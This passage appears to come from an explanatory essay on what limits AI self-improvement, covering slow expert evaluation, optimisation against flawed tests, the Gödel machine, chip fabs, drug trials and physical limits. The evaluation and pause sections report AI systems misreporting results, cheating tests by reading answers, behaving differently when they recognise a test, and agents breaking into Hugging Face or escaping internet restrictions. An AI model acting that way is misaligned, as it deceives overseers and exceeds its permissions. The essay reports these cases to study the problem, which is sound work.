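Kirgis and colleagues also had AI reviewers read the drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and its final reviews contained many of the researchers' main criticisms. But it listed serious faults beside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers.

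When one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, it went much the same way, except that the model used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The main faults were therefore probably not specific to one model or its scaffold.

Two papers are a tiny sample. If the trials were independent, two rejections alone would rule out only a success rate above about 78%. The detailed records of how the agents failed are better evidence than the number of rejections. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed both problems and released the reviews. Companies have since introduced stronger models, and the study can't show how they would perform.

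The study will stay useful for longer as evidence of how much work such tests take. To show that an agent produces an acceptable paper at least nine times in ten, an evaluator would need about 30 successes without a failure. Each run would need its own good unpublished paper, a group of authors willing to take part, and days of expert grading. The runs could all happen in the same week, but finding the papers and authors could take far longer.

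Ordinary peer review is quicker to arrange but much less accurate. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

### What happens when a system optimises a flawed test

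Every test measures something slightly different from what its designer wants to measure. This does little harm when a developer uses the test once, but more when a system generates thousands of versions of itself and keeps the highest scorer, because that version has often benefited from the test's errors.

In a simple model, a version's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. If quality and error have the same standard deviation, the top scorer among 1,000 versions will on average score about 4.6 above the mean, measured in standard deviations of true quality, and half of that lead will come from true quality. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of quality, the average lead grows to about 10.2, but only 1.0 of it comes from true quality. The top scorer is still better than average in both cases, but its score greatly exaggerates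 the gain.

Exploitable faults in a test can do more damage than random errors. If one version of the AI finds a way to read the answers, it scores 100% without solving anything. The developer then selects that version and trains its successors from it, even if another version was better. The harder the developer searches for better versions, the more likely it is that one of them finds the fault.

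A test can also lose its value without any cheating. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR once had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models, and many of them were about cybersecurity or training AI models. A company that trained its model on similar tasks could get it to solve one or two more, which would raise its measured time horizon considerably without making it much better at other work. METR has since added tasks, but companies can train for any fixed set of tasks in this way.

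Developers can keep some tests secret and use them only for a final check. But each time they use a secret test to choose between models, some information about the test affects the choice. After enough rounds they have optimised for that test too, and somebody has to write a new one, so a faster loop needs new tests sooner. Tests can also be faulty. METR has had to change or remove tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat, and finding such faults means reading what the models did.

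Safety testing is also difficult because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, with 36 capability tests. In a November summary of their work, METR reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looks fake. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate only under test conditions, so 3,000 perfect results provide little evidence about a model that behaves differently outside the test.

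Optimisation doesn't always lead to cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by their agents, which usually dropped an attractive claim when the evidence went against it. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five.

### Improving by proof or by benchmark

A self-improving system could in principle avoid flawed tests by proving that a change is an improvement. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a system, called the Gödel machine. It starts with a formal description of its own code, hardware, environment and goal. One part of the program works on ordinary tasks while another searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that making the change now would serve its goal better than continuing to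 search.

A valid proof that a change would help removes the need for repeated trials, and a computer can check it quickly. Finding the proof may take far longer, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some true statements cannot be proved within the machine's own rules, possibly including the statement that a particular change would help. Even a valid proof guarantees an improvement only if the description of the world it relies on is right.

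Proving that a change is an improvement may be practical when the change is narrow. For example, a system could prove that a new piece of code always gives the same output as the old one in fewer steps. But to prove that a new training method produces a better researcher, it would need a precise definition of good research and a theory of how training creates skill, and nobody has either.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang and colleagues, evaluates agents with benchmarks instead of proofs. According to Kirgis and colleagues, its coding agents modify their own code and form a branching archive, and the system keeps agents based on their scores on SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of programming problems. Some parts of the search process stay fixed.

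Testing works for changes that no one could prove useful, but the system has to test every new agent. If an agent scores 50% on 200 problems, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the system can't reliably recognise a gain of two or three points. It can also select agents for habits that help only on the benchmark, SWE-bench, and maintainers would often reject solutions that pass it.

The branching archive gives some protection, because the search can return to an earlier agent if a line of changes turns out badly. Keeping part of the process fixed also helps, because an agent that could rewrite its own scoring could raise its score without getting better at anything. But the fixed parts can't improve, which makes the system less fully self-improving than Schmidhuber's.

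A practical system would probably prove what it can define exactly and test the rest. Better AI mathematicians would make more proofs feasible, but they wouldn't help where it's hard to define what counts as an improvement.

### Delays that people choose

Some testing takes time because people decide that it should. Rodriguez warns that as development speeds up, there is less time to check that each new model is safe before it helps build the next. Outside evaluators already have trouble keeping up. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that because its capacity is limited, it measures some models well after their release and skips others.

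METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, while the company finished a new internal model every month or two. An evaluation that takes 11 weeks will therefore often end after the company has finished a newer model than the one being studied. More staff or permanent access could shorten evaluations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to give six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, though such access depends on each company's policy.

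Outside review can find faults that a company has missed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. METR found the survey too small and too coarse to support that conclusion, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report.

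In 2026, safety problems also led AI companies to pause training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

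Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The model evidently had new capabilities, but customers could not use them.

Shelving a release doesn't by itself slow self-improvement, because the company can still use the model for its own research. OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluation and any use of its most capable models with tools. A pause that broad stops much of the self-improvement loop. It also shows that a company can't always resolve a safety problem quickly by testing, because a dangerous agent needs a secure place to run.

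People might accept shorter delays as they come to trust the tests, and competitors that skip delays would pressure them to skip them too.

### Whether AI evaluators could remove the delay

AI systems could do much of this testing themselves. They read faster than people, work in parallel and can search thousands of records for cheating. Kirgis and colleagues also saw signs that judging research is easier than doing it, because the AI reviewers recognised faults that the agents couldn't fix. They note that a reliable reviewer could drive rapid progress, as developers could train research agents to satisfy it.

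AI systems are also getting better at designing tests. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations and had its staff grade the results. METR now rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. At that rate, models might produce good tests within another year or two.

The same results give reasons for doubt. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task with no automatic check. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations saw only bad papers, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

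An evaluator's mistakes matter most when they follow a pattern. A developer can compensate for an evaluator that misses a random 10% of failures by running about 11% more trials, but more trials don't help if it misses every failure of one kind. Two copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and a system trained to satisfy the evaluator will tend to find them. Using several different models, and evaluators that had no part in the training, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

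The evaluator also needs testing. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of failures, testers have to give it about 300 known failures, and it has to catch them all. A computer can supply the right answers for code, but for research judgement they have to come from experts or from waiting to see what worked. Testing the evaluator on research judgement therefore still depends on slow judgements.

People might have to check an evaluator's reliability only occasionally. If a month of expert work established that an evaluator was reliable, the evaluator could then judge thousands of models, taking minutes for each. In the hypothetical 100-day cycle, evaluation could shrink from 15 days to less than one. This is the best case for removing the bottleneck, and it is quite plausible for well-defined tasks.

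It would be less plausible during rapid self-improvement, because the evaluator's record would come from older, weaker systems. A new model might make mistakes that no earlier model made, or find a way to cheat that nobody had thought of. If experts needed a week to understand the first examples, the evaluator could not learn from their findings until then, however many models it could check in an afternoon.

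## Chips, laboratories and the laws of physics

So far, every step has run on chips the developer already had. A developer who needs far more chips, or a better kind, has to wait for factories, buildings and power. Other capabilities depend on results from a laboratory or a hospital, where a smarter system doesn't make cells or patients respond sooner.

### From a chip design to a working data centre

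Designing a chip is mostly thinking and computing. Engineers arrange billions of transistors, simulate the result and search it for errors. A capable AI system could probably do much of this far faster. The finished design then goes to a factory, or fab, where the pace depends mostly on machinery.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is preparing a new manufacturing process called A14. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said that developing such a process, building the factories and raising output now takes five to seven years. SemiWiki quotes him as saying earlier in the year that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output.

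Some dated examples come from the same call and from TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

| Step | Duration | What it mainly waits for |
|---|---|---|
| New process, from development to high volume | 5 to 7 years | Research, test wafers, construction |
| Building a fab | 2 to 3 years | Construction, equipment, permits |
| Ramping up a fab | 1 to 2 years | Machinery, and finding the causes of faults |
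| Second Arizona fab, from finished building to volume production | At least 14 months | Installing and tuning machinery |
| A14, from early customer designs to volume production | At least 17 months | A process that is still in development |

If building and ramping up take three to five of the five to seven years, about two years remain for developing the process. An AI system that did this development instantly would cut the total from roughly six years to four. This split is rough because the stages overlap and each involves both thinking and waiting. Engineers developing a process have to wait for test wafers (discs of silicon that carry the chips) to be made, and engineers ramping up a fab spend much of their time working out why chips fail.

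Wafers have also become slower to make. SEMI, the trade association for chip-making suppliers, calculates in *From Latency to Reaction* (2025) that the average time a wafer spends in a fab has grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, which doubles it over five years. SEMI attributes this to more complex processes, denser equipment and stricter quality control. If a test wafer takes three months and engineers need eight rounds of tests, each based on the last, the work takes two years even if they analyse every result in a second.

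Wafers spend part of their time in the fab queueing, which better management can reduce. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a job that needs *s* hours on a machine spends an average of *s*/(1 − *u*) hours there, where *u* is the share of the time that the machine is busy. The job therefore takes an average of 20 times as long as the work itself when the machine is busy 95% of the time, and five times as long at 80%. Real fabs schedule their work better than this model assumes, but the pattern is similar, and they can already move urgent batches ahead of others. An AI developer that owned a half-empty fab could get test chips much sooner than one that shared a full fab, but it would still have to wait for the hundreds of manufacturing steps.

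Wei says there are no shortcuts. He has an interest in saying so, since analysts were asking him about would-be competitors such as Terafab, Elon Musk's chip-making project. But TSMC also has strong reason to look for a shortcut. Wei said in April that supply was still very tight and that the company was trying hard to bring equipment in earlier. Extra money has mainly gone into building more fabs at once, which raises total output, but each fab still takes years. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion and announced another $100 billion for Arizona, where Wei expects four or more additional fabs.

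Once the chips exist, they need a building and electricity. A data centre is much simpler to build than a fab. In 2024, xAI put its first large cluster into an existing factory building in Memphis and had it running in 122 days, partly by installing gas turbines on site instead of waiting for the grid to supply all the power. A company that starts with an empty field and needs a new high-voltage line may wait years, because manufacturers of transformers and turbines have long backlogs of orders, the grid operator has to study how such a large customer would affect the network, and local authorities have to approve the plans.

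An AI system could do the grid study in minutes and draft the permit application in an afternoon. But the operator would have to trust the study, and officials may have to give neighbours time to object. A government could remove most of the wait for permission in a day by changing the rules, unlike the other waits, such as the time it takes to make a wafer.

### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development: improving AI software, improving chip technology so that each chip does more, and producing more chips. They expect the two hardware feedback loops to start more slowly because they involve longer delays, but argue that these could also become very fast.

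According to TSMC's figures, a new fab now takes four years to reach full output, in which time a one-month software loop could run 48 times. Improving chips through a better manufacturing process still takes the five to seven years. A better chip design for an existing process avoids that wait, though the developer still has to get the chips made, tested and installed.

The gain from each new process is also modest. TSMC says that at the same speed, A14 will use 25% to 30% less power than its 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production in late 2025. If power is the limit, that allows 33% to 43% more computing after two or three years. Better designs and simpler number formats add to this, which is why AI chips have improved faster than the processes used to make them.

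So if a software explosion lasted one year, nearly all the new chips that arrived during it would come from decisions people made before it began. TSMC plans to start volume production in new 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028, whatever AI systems discover in the meantime. AI developers could get some extra computing power sooner, because TSMC is converting older equipment to make newer chips and getting more output from its existing fabs. A company that uses half its chips to serve customers could also double its research computing overnight by turning those customers away, but only once.

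The hardware loops matter more if software progress stalls. An AI system that had found every useful improvement to its software would need more or better chips to improve further. Its next generation would then take years instead of weeks, at least until the system had changed how people make chips.

### Waiting for cells and patients

A system that needs facts from biology faces the same problem. To study what a gene does, a researcher may alter it in one human cell and grow that cell into a colony. Human cells in culture typically divide about once a day. Growing one cell into a million takes 20 rounds of division (2²⁰ is just over a million), or about 20 days. Bacteria such as *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes and reach a million cells in under seven hours.

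More thinking can't make the human cells divide much faster, but it can reduce the number of divisions needed. An instrument that needs only 1,000 cells halves the wait to ten days, and one that can read a single cell removes the need to grow more. Then the researcher only has to wait for the gene to have its effect, which could take an hour, or weeks if the cell has to develop into a neuron.

A drug trial has two separate sources of delay. One is the number of cases a trial needs to tell a real effect from luck. In a trial that compares two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of deaths that must occur before the researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect:

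deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *h*)²

Here *h* is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. If a cancer drug extends the typical survival time from 12 months to 15, *h* is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 deaths to show the benefit. If all the patients start on the same day, that takes about 19 months with 1,000 patients and less than six weeks with 10,000. If the drug doubled survival to 24 months, the trial would need only about 65 deaths, which would take under seven weeks with 1,000 patients.

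The other source of delay is the time the drug takes to work, which adding patients can't shorten. These calculations assume that the drug starts to save lives at once. If it has no effect for the first six months, deaths in those months can't be used to measure its benefit, and even a trial with every patient in the world would take longer than six months.

Real trials also include time to recruit patients and for regulators to decide. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, far faster than usual, and argues that they could have done it in about two. He blames bureaucracy for some of the usual delay but thinks much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work, as the formula suggests. A system that designed more effective drugs would therefore also shorten the trials.

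### The marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's essay, from 2024, borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it has run out of planes, another pilot adds little. In the same way, he asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. He lists five things that could limit a very intelligent system:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, hardware and people;
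- a lack of data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many good theories but too few measurements to choose between them;
- the intrinsic complexity of chaotic systems, which nobody can predict far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- physical laws, such as the speed of light.

In chaotic systems, the returns to more precise measurement can fall sharply. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only about ten more.

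Amodei still expects high returns for biology as a whole. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, may drive more than half of the field's progress, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. His best example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This is good evidence that a missing idea caused that delay, but weaker evidence about biology in general, because we remember the overlooked ideas that worked. An AI searching old papers for the next CRISPR would find many ideas that seemed just as good, and most would probably fail in the laboratory.

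Amodei guesses overall that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the slightly bolder suggestion that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace. He believes that experiments have a fixed delay and that researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times, while any number of projects can run side by side. If each project needs five rounds of three months, none will finish in the first year, however many are running. Over ten years, that initial wait hardly matters.

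### Ways around the wait

A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these limits. Amodei partly agrees. He expects the limits to hold AI back at first, but thinks AI will increasingly find ways around them, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals. By his figures, that would replace an experiment lasting months with one lasting days or weeks.

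Simulation saves the most time where scientists already know the rules or have plenty of measurements. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, can replace laboratory work that used to take months, but it learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. If a drug project needs 20 rounds of experiments lasting three weeks each, replacing 18 with simulation would cut the laboratory work from 60 weeks to six. The last two rounds are harder to drop because researchers need them to check whether the simulation left out something that matters in a living cell.

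Running experiments in parallel can save time even when the result of each one determines which to run next. If an experiment has ten possible results, a laboratory can run all ten possible follow-ups at the same time as the first experiment. Two rounds then take as long as one. Running three rounds at once requires 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments, of which only three are useful. Each further round multiplies the number of experiments by about ten, so even a very rich laboratory could save the time of only a few rounds. It couldn't save any if the follow-up needed something that the first experiment produced, such as a new strain of cells.

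More informative experiments reduce the number of rounds with fewer resources. The earlier search through 1,000 explanations needed ten yes-or-no tests, but three would be enough if each had ten equally likely results. A single measurement with enough detail might identify the right explanation. Better instruments have often reduced the number of rounds needed in biology, and Amodei expects AI to invent more of them. Even a single measurement, however, takes as long as the cell, animal or patient takes to respond.

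Robots could speed up construction and laboratory work. A robot working around the clock works 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a person with a 40-hour job, though fabs and large building sites often run several shifts already. Robots could also make more robots. If a set of robots and factories took a year to copy itself, one set would become about 1,000 in ten years. If copying took six months, one set would become about a million, but the first copy would still take six months. Ord expects the same kind of minimum generation time for AI development as a whole.

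Chemistry and heat, rather than labour, would take up some of those six months. Builders usually rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, because it hardens slowly. A planner could avoid that wait by using a faster mix or bolting together steel parts, but a steelworks would need time to cast and cool those parts. Getting around one slow process often means relying on another that is faster but still takes time.

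The four methods also work well together. A system could simulate most of its experiments and run the rest in parallel, using better instruments and robots that work through the night. This could quite possibly cut a project from five years to six months. Cutting it to a day would require every remaining physical process to finish within that day, and many take longer.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

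Fundamental physics sets some limits that no design can avoid, and the physicist Rolf Landauer found one of them. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The laws of physics don't allow information to vanish, so the lost distinction has to go into the surroundings, where it appears as heat. The heat is at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

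where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that switching one logic gate in a present chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum. Fetching a bit from memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, more than a billion times the minimum.

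Most of this gap would remain even with excellent engineering. Heat would cause constant errors in a switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy, and a reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times as much. The wires between switches also use energy whenever they carry a signal, and their electrical properties have barely improved in a decade or two. Given these limits, Ho and colleagues estimate that today's type of chip could become about 200 times as efficient as it was in 2023, though the estimate is uncertain by more than a factor of ten. The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 20 years.

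Landauer's limit can also be avoided in principle, because it applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to do any computation with reversible steps, which don't lose information. Nobody builds AI chips this way, and Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate.

Training runs could still be short. The largest run of 2024 used around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If each were a simple 4-bit operation, Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that 2023 chips would need about 4 × 10¹² joules. A site drawing one gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would use that much energy in a little over an hour. The 16-bit arithmetic common in training would take closer to a day. At the estimated limit of efficiency, the 4-bit version would take about 20 seconds. These times account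 only for energy, not for the time chips spend waiting for one another, which is why the shortest runs in the earlier estimates still took hours.

### How fast matter can compute

Energy also limits the speed of each operation. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least a time of *πħ*/2*E* to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant (about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). Flipping a bit is such a change. A computer can therefore perform at most

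operations per second = 2*E* / *πħ*

Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer. If all of its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by Einstein's *E* = *mc*², and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly.

For comparison, Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If every transistor switched in every cycle, which is far more than really do, the chip would make about 1.5 × 10²⁰ switches a second. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be more than 10³⁰ times faster.

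Nobody could build a machine close to this bound. Almost all of a real computer's energy is in its mass, and releasing it would destroy the computer. Real chips also use billions of electrons for each bit, which makes them reliable and practical to manufacture. The bound may not be the right one, since *Quantum speed limits* (2017) cites later work that found energy alone does not determine how fast a computer can run.

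A more realistic comparison uses the energy a chip actually uses. By the same formula, a gate that uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules could switch in about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. One clock cycle of an H100 is over 300 million times as long. Heat, wiring and manufacturing limit chip speed long before quantum mechanics does.

### Signals and distance

The speed of light is the one fundamental limit that engineers already have to plan around. Light travels 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, so a signal can't cross a large machine within a cycle. In glass fibre, light covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart takes 10 milliseconds. No future system could cut this below 6.7 milliseconds, the round-trip time in a vacuum.

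These delays are tiny compared with a development cycle of hours or days. Two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart can exchange 360,000 messages and replies in an hour, one after another. Waiting for one such exchange at every step would add 17 minutes to a training run of 100,000 steps. A round trip through fibre to the other side of the world takes about a fifth of a second.

The speed of light would matter if development times fell below a second. Light travels 200 metres through fibre in a microsecond, so the two ends of a data centre one kilometre long couldn't exchange a message in that time. Development time therefore can't literally approach zero for a system of that size. The laws of physics would allow a development cycle of a few hours, provided that it didn't require building a new factory or waiting longer than that for a living thing to respond.
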